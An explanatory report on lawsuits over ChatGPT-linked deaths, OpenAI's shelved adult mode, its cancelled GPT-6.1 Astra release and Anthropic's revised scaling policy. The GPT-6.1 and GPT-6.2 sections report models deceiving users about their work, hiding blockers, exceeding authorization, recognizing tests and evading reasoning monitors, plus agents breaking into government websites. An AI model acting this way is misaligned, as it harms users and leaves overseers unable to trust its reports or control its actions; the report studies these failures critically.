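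Tech Justice Law announced three more suits on October 16, 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old who, it said, had no history of mental health problems. It expected all three to join the coordinated proceeding. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued in California later that month, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. Their case tests whether OpenAI is liable for dangerous medical advice when nobody alleges that the user wanted to die.

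By the end of October, private plaintiffs had brought at least 22 suits against OpenAI over deaths and injuries, and the true number is probably higher. The 22 are the 12 coordinated cases and the one that Murphy left out, *Lyons* and another family's suit from June, the four from October, and three over a shooting in Florida. As of about December 1, the families in San Francisco were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

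### The Florida State University suits

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, after state authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had given the gunman information relevant to the attack (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Her claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and battery. She alleges that ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" between the gunman's messages or was never designed to recognize the threat.

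These cases are harder to win than Raine's because the person who used ChatGPT was not the victim, and courts are often reluctant to hold a company liable for someone else's deliberate crime. Brown (2026) argued in an opinion column, *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, that the chatbot gave neutral answers to questions that did not obviously reveal a plan to kill. Joshi's lawyers need the messages to look alarming as a series, even if each one seemed harmless. The case is therefore another dispute about long conversations, which single-question tests cannot assess.

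OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits. In September 2026 it argued that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October it asked for the dismissal of three suits on wider grounds, arguing that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

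If the court accepts the second argument, the plaintiffs would have to rely on negligence and show that OpenAI owed a duty to people who had never used ChatGPT. They can cite the Florida ruling that treated Character.AI's app as a product for claims about its design. OpenAI can respond that the gunman's questions concerned information, not a design feature such as a missing age check.

The facts in Florida favor OpenAI more than those in the Raine case do, so Florida is a better place for the company to test the product argument. A Florida decision would not bind the California courts, but either side could cite a favorable ruling there. A ruling against OpenAI would carry more force than one for it, because the company would have lost on relatively favorable facts.

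### California's bar on blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument to a Canadian tribunal in a 2024 case, saying in effect that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed.

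Without AB 316, OpenAI might argue that it never wrote or approved the replies Adam received and that the model produced them on its own. Under the law, OpenAI must defend its decisions about training, testing and release. Since Adam died before the law took effect, a court may have to decide whether the law applies to his parents' case.

AB 316 still lets developers argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that the AI did not cause it, or that someone else was at fault. OpenAI's main defenses in *Raine* are of these kinds, so the law probably changes little in that case. It would matter more in a case where an AI agent did something that neither its developer nor its user had asked for.

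### The safeguards that followed

OpenAI began announcing new protections almost as soon as the Raines had sued. Several of them resemble what the parents asked the court to order, but in a milder form:

| OpenAI's measure | Date | The Raines' demand |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls, which families may choose to use | September 2025 | Parental consent and controls for every minor |
| Routing of conversations that show acute distress to slower "reasoning" models | Announced September 2025 | An automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm |
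| Age prediction, which estimates from a person's use of ChatGPT whether they are under 18 | Announced September 2025, wider rollout from January 2026 | Mandatory age verification |
| A Council on Well-Being and AI, which advises the company | October 2025 | Quarterly audits by an independent monitor |

The Raines call the changes cosmetic. They complain that parents must find and switch on the controls, that none of the council's eight members is an expert in suicide prevention, and that OpenAI has not restored its 2022 refusal rule. They cite a Washington Post reporter who got around the parental controls within minutes. Some of their criticisms may be outdated. They wrote in October 2025 that the controls did not alert parents when a child discussed self-harm, but OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) states that parents receive safety notifications about their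 teenagers' use.

The timing strongly suggests that the lawsuit sped up these measures. OpenAI published its admission about long conversations on the day the Raines sued and introduced parental controls the following month. It announced plans for age prediction on September 16, the day bereaved parents testified before the Senate. Engineers could hardly have designed all of this in three weeks, so some of the work was probably already under way. Internal plans from before the suit would show how much it changed the measures, beyond speeding them up. The lawsuit also led to the family's testimony and the press coverage, so legal pressure is difficult to separate from public pressure.

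In its February 2026 update, OpenAI promised a "trusted contact" feature, which would let adult users choose someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user seemed to need support. It also described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. The Raines say OpenAI should have run such tests before it released GPT-4o.

The court and the type of claim may determine whether a jury hears about these improvements. California does not let plaintiffs use a company's later precautions to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix a danger. Its supreme court decided in 1974 that this protection does not cover strict product liability, but the federal rule covers both kinds of claim. If ChatGPT counts as a product, the Raines could therefore present the safeguards as proof that a safer design was possible. Soelberg's estate, which is suing in federal court,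 would generally first have to show that OpenAI disputed that a safer design was possible.

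## The ChatGPT adult mode that was delayed and then shelved

While OpenAI was adding safeguards for teenagers, it was preparing to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults. Sam Altman promised the feature in October 2025, and OpenAI postponed it twice before shelving it in March 2026. One of the company's advisers had warned that it risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". No other public case connects concern about self-harm so closely with a feature that a frontier lab held back. But OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two months after that warning, and by the time it stopped, it had several other reasons to stop.

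### A promise that surprised the staff

OpenAI had been considering adult content since at least May 2024, when it wrote that it was exploring whether to allow erotica "in age-appropriate contexts", Michigan Public (2024) reported. In August 2025 Altman still described sexual content as a temptation the company had resisted. When an interviewer asked him for a decision that had been good for the world but bad for OpenAI's chances of winning, he paused for a long time and answered, "we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet", according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*. He had just said that some short-term measures would "juice growth or revenue" but conflict with the company's long-term goal of serving its users.

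On October 14, 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He said the company could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" and would allow "erotica for verified adults" in December. He made this promise seven weeks after the Raines sued, so their case had not deterred him.

Altman seems to have made the announcement with little preparation. Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025) cites several people who said it was unplanned and surprised the company's press team. He also gave employees no notice, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose role was to advise on this kind of question. Testers and lawyers could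 still examine the feature before its release, but they had to work toward a public deadline that many had not known about.

OpenAI missed the deadline. In December, Fidji Simo of OpenAI said adult mode would arrive in the first quarter of 2026 because the company wanted to get better at predicting users' ages first (Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*). Ekpotu (2026) adds in *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* that Altman's "code red" memo had moved staff to other work. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction worldwide on January 20. In early March it postponed adult mode again without giving a new date, and on March 26 it confirmed that the feature was on hold indefinitely.

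### The commercial case

Adult mode could have attracted more subscribers and increased the time people spent on ChatGPT. Altman announced it amid reports that people were spending less time on the chatbot, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). Roytburg's *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI's new plan to allow adults-only erotica* (2025) reported that Deutsche Bank analysts had found that consumer spending on ChatGPT had "stalled". Elon Musk's company xAI was already offering paying users of its Grok chatbot an animated character that flirted with them.

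Zilan Qian, a researcher at Oxford University's China Policy Lab, estimated that about 29 million people were actively using chatbots designed for romantic or sexual relationships. She told O'Brien (2025), in *Dating chatbot expert*, that erotic content would bring OpenAI "quick money". If one in ten of those people had subscribed to ChatGPT for adult mode at $20 a month, OpenAI would have earned about $700 million a year. That is roughly half a percent of its average annual computing commitments, so it would have done little to close the company's financial gap.

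Earning money from adult content could also have created new business problems for OpenAI. Civitai, a website for AI-generated art, tried to attract users by allowing sexual content, and credit card processors and others later put pressure on it. The site blocked deepfakes of real people in 2025, and engagement fell. The investor Mark Cuban questioned why OpenAI would take the risk, predicting that it would lose families altogether because no parent would trust its age checks.

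### The council's warning

OpenAI briefed the council on its plans in January 2026. All eight members objected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which also drew on the Journal's investigation. They expected that some users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get access to adult mode. The member who spoke of a "sexy suicide coach" was referring to people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

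The warning is plausible because OpenAI had admitted the previous August that its safety training can weaken as a conversation grows longer. A person who treats the chatbot as a lover will probably talk to it for longer and take its replies more seriously than someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet. Adult mode could therefore have drawn lonely users into long conversations, where the safeguards were least reliable. The council had no measurements of this effect because the product did not exist yet. Some adults would have used adult mode only to write fiction.

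Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, made a similar distinction after Altman's post. She wrote that people often conflate AI erotica with AI romantic relationships, and that the relationships worried her more because they could make users vulnerable to the company. OpenAI tried to separate the two. A spokesperson told the Journal that the feature would produce text closer to "smut" than pornography, and that the company was training its models to discourage exclusive emotional bonds, according to NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases*. But in the post announcing erotica, Altman had also promised a ChatGPT that "behaves more like what people liked about 4o", and many of those people had liked 4o's warmth.

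The council could only advise, and OpenAI told its members it would go ahead despite their objections. Their warning may have strengthened the position of employees who opposed the feature, but it did not stop the work.

Some employees had recorded similar concerns in internal documents, including compulsive use and a drift toward more extreme material. One former senior employee told the Financial Times that the plan had contributed to their decision to leave. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, also criticized the plan, and OpenAI dismissed her soon afterward. The company said her departure was unrelated to her objections and cited an allegation of discrimination. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to TechRadar, and no public evidence settles the dispute.

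### A 12 percent error rate

At one stage of testing, OpenAI's age prediction system reportedly classified about 12 percent of minors as adults.

ChatGPT reportedly had about 100 million users under 18 each week. An error rate of 12 percent would misclassify 12 million of them as adults and give them the adult version. Most of these minors would probably never look for erotica, and users would have had to switch adult mode on in their settings. If one in 20 of these minors did so, the feature would reach 600,000 of them.

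OpenAI could reduce this number by requiring stronger evidence before it treats someone as an adult, but it would then misclassify more adults as minors. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in March 2026, so roughly 800 million were adults. If a stricter setting wrongly flagged 5 percent of those adults, 40 million people, including some paying customers, would lose access to adult features until they proved their age, for example by sending a selfie to Persona, an outside verification service.

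The company had said it would put users in the under-18 version whenever it could not confidently confirm their age (Fortune (2025)). That rule would not protect a 16-year-old who writes like an adult if the system confidently classified them as one.

Later accounts are less precise. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the system had an error rate of about 10 percent and so could misclassify one user in ten. Most of those errors could be adults misclassified as minors, which is annoying but much less dangerous than the reverse. The 12 percent figure is more useful because it counts only minors misclassified as adults.

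Accounts also differ on whether adult mode would have relied on this system alone. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was using age prediction instead of firm identity checks, but Business Today (2026) expected that users would have to verify that they were over 18. If OpenAI had required an identity document from everyone who turned the feature on, the 12 percent figure would have mattered much less. In its reply to the Journal, OpenAI did not dispute the figure but said that its system performed in line with industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

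### Filtering the training data

Engineers also had trouble controlling what the model wrote. OpenAI had trained its models for years to avoid explicit sexual content, and adult mode required them to produce some of it while still refusing the rest. When engineers trained models on data that included sexual material, the models produced scenes of illegal acts, such as incest, which were hard to filter out. The company also had to block scenes involving children or nonconsensual sex.

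These categories are hard to separate because a forbidden scene may use nearly the same words as a permitted one and differ only in a character's age or consent. A user can also introduce that difference many messages into a story. A filter strict enough to catch every such case would also block many of the lawful requests the feature was meant to allow. OpenAI's plan to limit adult mode to text avoided the greater danger of sexual images of real people but did not solve this problem.

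### Why investors objected

Two people told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The rough estimate of $700 million a year supports the investors' view. They preferred a "super app" that would combine ChatGPT with coding tools and sell to businesses. OpenAI was then considering a stock market listing as early as the end of 2026, and a scandal over children and sexual content could have hurt the listing.

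Investors also had the recent example of Grok. It had generated sexual images of children, and even after xAI issued a fix, users could still make sexualized images of people who had not consented, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). ChatGPT's text-only adult mode could not have caused that harm, but investors may have expected the public to treat the two products alike.

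The objections to adult mode are the clearest reported case of OpenAI's investors favoring caution about a product. But the feature would have earned little compared with the company's main products, so the objections are poor evidence that investors would have supported delaying a model like GPT-5.2, on which much more revenue depended.

### OpenAI's reasons and the press accounts

OpenAI gave a different reason each time it put the feature off, and reporters' sources usually added others:

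| Date | OpenAI's stated reason | What the press accounts add |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | It needed better age prediction | The "code red" had moved staff to other work |
| Early March 2026 | It wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, and "getting the experience right will take more time" | The council had objected, and age prediction and content filters were still unreliable |
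| March 26, 2026 | It wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment | Staff and investors had objected, and executives were cutting side projects |

OpenAI's stated reasons mostly fit the press accounts but are less complete. In early March, a spokesperson listed the work that would come first, such as improvements in intelligence and personality (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*), but did not mention that the company's own advisers had unanimously opposed the feature. Later that month, OpenAI came closer to the advisers' concern when it acknowledged that the effects of emotional attachment needed study. That explanation also served the company's interests, because a pause for research sounds more responsible than dropping a product that investors disliked.

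Business priorities probably explain the decision to shelve adult mode better than OpenAI's wish for research does. In the same week, OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora and scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT, and neither product is central to the self-harm lawsuits. Safety concerns better explain why adult mode had not been released by then. If reliable age prediction had been ready in December, OpenAI might well have launched the feature on Altman's original schedule, before executives began cutting side projects.

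### Whether legal review played a part

No public evidence shows that OpenAI's lawyers delayed or stopped adult mode. The company never cited legal advice, and the reports based on unnamed sources describe objections from advisers, staff and investors but do not mention a legal review. Lawyers almost certainly examined the plan, but attorney-client privilege would normally keep their advice private.

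They would have had good reasons to object. In *Raine*, OpenAI argues that Adam misused ChatGPT in ways it could not have foreseen. It could hardly say that about someone who became attached to the chatbot through a feature designed for intimate conversation. A bereaved family could also have obtained the age prediction results and testimony about the council's warning, and used them to argue that OpenAI knew of the danger before launching the feature. The warning would have been particularly useful to a family seeking punitive damages.

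Some indirect evidence suggests that legal risk mattered. In the week it shelved adult mode, OpenAI listed the injury suits among the top risks to its business in a document for investors. An AFP report, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), noted that the US Federal Trade Commission was also examining how chatbots affect children. Gus Hurwitz of the University of Pennsylvania's law school told Axios that he saw the retreat first as "a pure business decision", but added that this was a bad time to "spook potential investors" with legal or political uncertainty. If he is right, the lawsuits may have influenced the decision through investors' fears, even if no lawyer vetoed the feature.

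But OpenAI kept preparing adult mode after seven more families and users sued in November 2025 and the Connecticut murder suit followed in December. The lawsuits made adult mode riskier, but they do not explain why the company gave it up in March rather than earlier.

### Since the shelving

OpenAI had not revived the plan by September 2026. That month, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature had no launch date, although the company had not formally canceled it.

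OpenAI tightened its rules for younger users in August 2026, when it began moving every user it identifies as under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and does not imply that the chatbot has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). Two months later, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media tested that version and found that some of the promised protections did not work (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). OpenAI would need both accurate age prediction and a dependable teen version before it could safely offer adult mode, because correctly identifying a 15-year-old does little good if the protections fail.

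## GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI decided not to release

Adult mode was an optional feature that would have earned OpenAI little. On September 28, 2026, the company cancelled the release of an entire model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) described this as a rare case of a major AI developer abandoning a release because of safety concerns.

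### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Jain told the Journal that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go beyond what the user had authorized.

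Reporters disagreed about whether OpenAI had canceled the model or only postponed it. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story, called the decision a delay. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release it. Cancellation fits later events better, because the next Astra model OpenAI launched was GPT-6.2.

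None of these reports names the person who made the final decision. Under OpenAI's published procedure, Sam Altman or his delegate would have made it. Altman had been publicly calling for the industry to slow down, so the researchers probably met less resistance than the safety teams that reportedly asked for more time before GPT-4o's launch.

The reports also describe the test results only in words. Because OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, it did not have to publish the model's scores in a system card. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

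### Deception and unauthorized action

Both faults matter most when a model works as an agent, using files, websites and other software to carry out a task. OpenAI calls the second fault "scope authorization". GPT-6.1 Astra would continue with a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

In an invented example, a shop owner asks an agent to fix an error on a payment page and tells it not to touch the customer database. The agent can't find the error in the page, so it changes some records in the database, and the page starts working. The agent has acted outside its authorization. If it then reports only that it fixed the page, it also deceives the owner, who has no reason to check whether customers' records are still correct. The deception makes the unauthorized change worse, because an honest report would at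 least have let the owner undo the damage.

Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it can also make it more likely to overstep, because a persistent model that is denied access will look for another way in instead of giving up. Jain said that OpenAI had to balance the model's persistence against unauthorized behavior. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told the Science Media Centre that being asked to achieve a goal does not give a system permission to take any action that might help.

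OpenAI already had tests for problems of both kinds. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published on September 3, has sections on whether the model respects warnings and restrictions, and on whether it deceives users about its coding work or about a broken search tool. OpenAI noted in the card's change log that it had updated some of its alignment tests by September 22, less than a week before it decided not to release GPT-6.1. It also ran GPT-6 Astra on the updated tests, so it could compare the two models fairly even if the updated tests were stricter.

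The self-harm lawsuits began after someone had died, and the families have to argue about what OpenAI could have discovered earlier. OpenAI's stated reason for not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra was behavior it had measured in testing, and no report of the decision mentions an injured user. That behavior was also easier to measure than the effect of months of conversation on a lonely teenager, for which testers have no similar record. They can compare an agent's report with a log of its actions and see whether it changed a file it was told to leave alone.

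### Who had the power to stop it

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework only partly fits this case, because its thresholds concern what a model can do, such as carry out a cyberattack, while Jain described what GPT-6.1 Astra tended to do. Ability still matters, however. OpenAI had rated the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity, its highest level of danger, and a model with similar abilities can do far more damage when it ignores its limits than a weak model can. The reports do not say whether GPT-6.1 broke a specific rule in the framework.

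The board's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest formal power to stop a release. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, two weeks after the launch of GPT-4o, and Altman was one of its first members. He left that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management and put Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, in charge.

The committee's power became part of an agreement with two states in October 2025. OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change in court, and OpenAI accepted conditions in return for their agreement not to. Three of these conditions affect releases:

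- The committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
- The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the corporation, and its chair may not be a director of the corporation.
- When the corporation's directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.

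These terms give the committee more authority than the Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. They also make OpenAI's promise harder to withdraw quietly, because two state officials have it in writing. But the committee depends on OpenAI's staff for most of what it knows about a model, and it can act only if they report bad results in time.

There is no public evidence that the committee stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The press accounts credit OpenAI's researchers and do not mention the committee. This omission is weak evidence that the committee was not involved, since it works in private. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. The committee could also have influenced the decision without voting, if managers expected it to object and dropped the model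 first. Its minutes, or a statement by either attorney general, would show whether it reviewed the test results.

Barez called the decision "great news" but argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process, and that outsiders need a way to find out how the company makes them. The 2025 agreements partly address his concerns, because the committee's power is no longer purely voluntary, but they don't give the public a way to check whether the committee uses that power.

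### Why OpenAI gave up the model

The test results are the best-supported explanation for the decision. Jain gave them on the record and in some detail, even though that meant admitting that OpenAI's newest model was less honest than the one it was already selling. They also explain why OpenAI dropped this model and kept GPT-6 Astra on the market. GPT-6.1 reversed an improvement OpenAI had made with GPT-6 Astra. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorized scope more often than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

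The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise, made after the sycophantic update of April 2025, to let behavior problems block a launch. But it was easier in one respect than the decision on that update, because this time the tests supported the staff's concerns. It does not show what OpenAI would do if staff were worried but the scores were good.

The events of the summer help explain why these results mattered so much. OpenAI's agents had taken part in a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI wrote that later tests suggested the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the danger was greatest inside the company, where agents ran without all of those protections. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, reported on September 17 that OpenAI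 doubted whether the industry could responsibly keep scaling up its models at maximum speed for much longer. The company then disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without authorization. In the week before it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards.

GPT-6.1 Astra was therefore worse at what had just gone wrong in public. If OpenAI had seen the same scores a year earlier, it might have treated them as a flaw to fix in the next update. But if the model failed a launch rule that OpenAI had written before the summer, that would show that the incidents made less difference to the decision. Keeping the model from users did not remove every risk, because OpenAI could still run it internally. Jain seemed to recognize this when she said that the company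 wanted its models to be safe in its own testing as well as when customers use them.

Reputation gave OpenAI another reason to hold the model back. AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the day after the announcement, and Altman was due to open OpenAI's annual developer conference. He had just warned that the industry was moving too fast, so launching a model that tested worse than the last one would have been awkward for him. OpenAI's planned stock market listing probably mattered less, since Altman had ruled it out for 2026. Nobody has published evidence that reputation decided the matter, and the company would have gained less from the announcement if its tests had found nothing wrong.

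Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI for health at the University of Sheffield, welcomed the decision as "one small step" but told the Science Media Centre that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change he sees. He wanted governments to set enforceable limits instead.

OpenAI also had legal reasons for caution, although none of the reports mentions its lawyers. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 and the shop owner in the earlier example had lost years of customer records, the owner could have obtained the test results in discovery. They would be strong evidence for a claim of negligence or failure to warn, because the owner could use them to argue that OpenAI knew the model overstepped and that the model hid what it had done. California's AB 316 would have prevented OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the agent acted on its own. This risk is real, but nobody had sued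 over the model, since nobody outside the company was using it. The existing injury suits are mostly about GPT-4o's conversations, and Florida's court request of September 28 could not have prompted the tests because OpenAI had already run them.

Dropping GPT-6.1 also cost OpenAI little. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and remained on sale, and OpenAI was already planning more capable models. It could reportedly do most of the training for GPT-6.1 within about a week, so it did not lose years of work. GPT-6.2 followed 50 days after the announcement. If GPT-6.1 would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 2 percent, a figure chosen for illustration, the company gave up at most about one day's revenue, or $110 million at its rate in August. OpenAI also kept expanding its business in agents. The day after the announcement, it added a section to GPT-6 Astra's system card about "dots", always-on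 agents that run on that model.

OpenAI probably faced less competitive pressure than in December 2025, when it was hurrying to answer Gemini 3. In September 2026, Altman and other industry leaders were calling for a slowdown, and a delay puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals may be slowing down too.

OpenAI's caution was thus probably sincere, but the decision was fairly easy. The test results gave the company a specific reason not to release the model, the summer's incidents made that reason hard to ignore, and a successor was close enough to limit the loss. Holding back a major model for six months while a competitor released its own would be much stronger evidence that safety test results can lead a company to act against its commercial interests.

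### GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a second model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, 2026. If GPT-6.1 had come out in October as planned, customers would have had a new Astra model between two and a half and seven weeks sooner. Either OpenAI had resumed the training it paused in September, or the pause had not covered GPT-6.2's training.

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more dangerous in some respects. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. It also had a Critical rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

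Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, went through the system card's main findings, which cover both of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1:

| Model | Honesty about its own work | Staying within its authorization |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, released September 3 | The standard of comparison for the later models | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, dropped September 28 | Worse than its predecessor | Worse than its predecessor |
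| GPT-6.2 Astra, released November 17 | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it knew about | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly of work as an agent |

The authorization problem seems largely resolved in GPT-6.2, but the model was still less honest than GPT-6 Astra in at least one way. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which appears to refer to this tendency to hide whatever prevented the model from finishing a task. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relayed a report by the news site The New Stack that OpenAI's tests had found the model twice as likely to hide coding failures. The report's headline does not name the comparison model. The effect on users also depends on the starting rate, since an increase from 1 percent to 2 percent would affect far fewer of them than one from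 20 percent to 40 percent.

GPT-6.2 would also have failed a rule that a new model must be at least as honest as the last one, so OpenAI's "bar" cannot have been simply that. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse than GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have rejected it mainly for its problem with authorization. OpenAI may also have relied on the new safeguards to catch what training had not fixed. A less favorable explanation is that the company lowered its standard to avoid skipping two versions in a row. Scores for all three models on the same tests would largely settle the question.

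Even good scores for GPT-6.2 would not be entirely reassuring. The model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested, and a model that can recognize tests may behave differently in real use. In some tests, GPT-6.2 was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argued that similar scores on such tests mean OpenAI is losing ground. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily fix the cause.

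In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that most of the early user feedback he had seen was negative and that "mission creep", in which the model goes beyond what the user wanted, was common. This is his impression rather than a measurement, and people annoyed with a model are more likely to write about it. Altman called the models' abilities extraordinary but acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do to make them "nice to work with".

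## Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause and its stock market listing

OpenAI chose to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, and no report of the decision named a rule that required it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had such a rule from September 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Nine months later it sold shares to the public and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

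### How the pause was meant to work

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined a series of capability levels and, for each one, the safeguards the company would need to keep the risk of a catastrophe acceptable. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next set of safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

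Suppose the threshold is a model that can help someone with a basic science education make a biological weapon. The required safeguards are strong protection against theft of the model and filters that block such help. In March, tests show that the current model falls short of the threshold but that its successor will probably cross it in June. The engineers need until September to finish the filters, so the company has to stop training for about three months. Managers can still argue about whether the filters are good enough, but they have already agreed not to argue that the delay would cost too much.

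The promise was less absolute than some later accounts suggest. In the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that its system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if progress outran its safety procedures. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), a summary of a Time magazine report, describes a stronger commitment never to train or release a model without guaranteeing adequate safety measures in advance. Anthropic also chose the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results itself. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its third level of safeguards without announcing a pause. The rule probably affected Anthropic's preparations for a launch more than the launch date.

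### What replaced it

Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy on February 24, 2026. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

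Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with promises to publish a roadmap of its planned safety work, to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has a section on outside review of the Risk Reports. Under the old rule, a test result could require the company to stop. Now the result goes into a report, which gives outsiders more information about the risks. Executives decide whether the plan to develop or release the model is adequate, so they have more freedom to go ahead than before.

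Competition is the best-supported explanation for the change. Anthropic gave this reason itself, although it was an awkward one for a company with a reputation for safety to admit. Investors may also have mattered. *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that Anthropic secured $30 billion in new funding at about the same time, but there is no public evidence that investors asked for the change. Dropping a promise it might break also reduced Anthropic's risk of facing a deception claim, though none of these accounts mentions legal advice. The change would look worse if Anthropic had expected its next models to cross a threshold before the safeguards were ready, because it would then have removed the rule just as it was about to apply.

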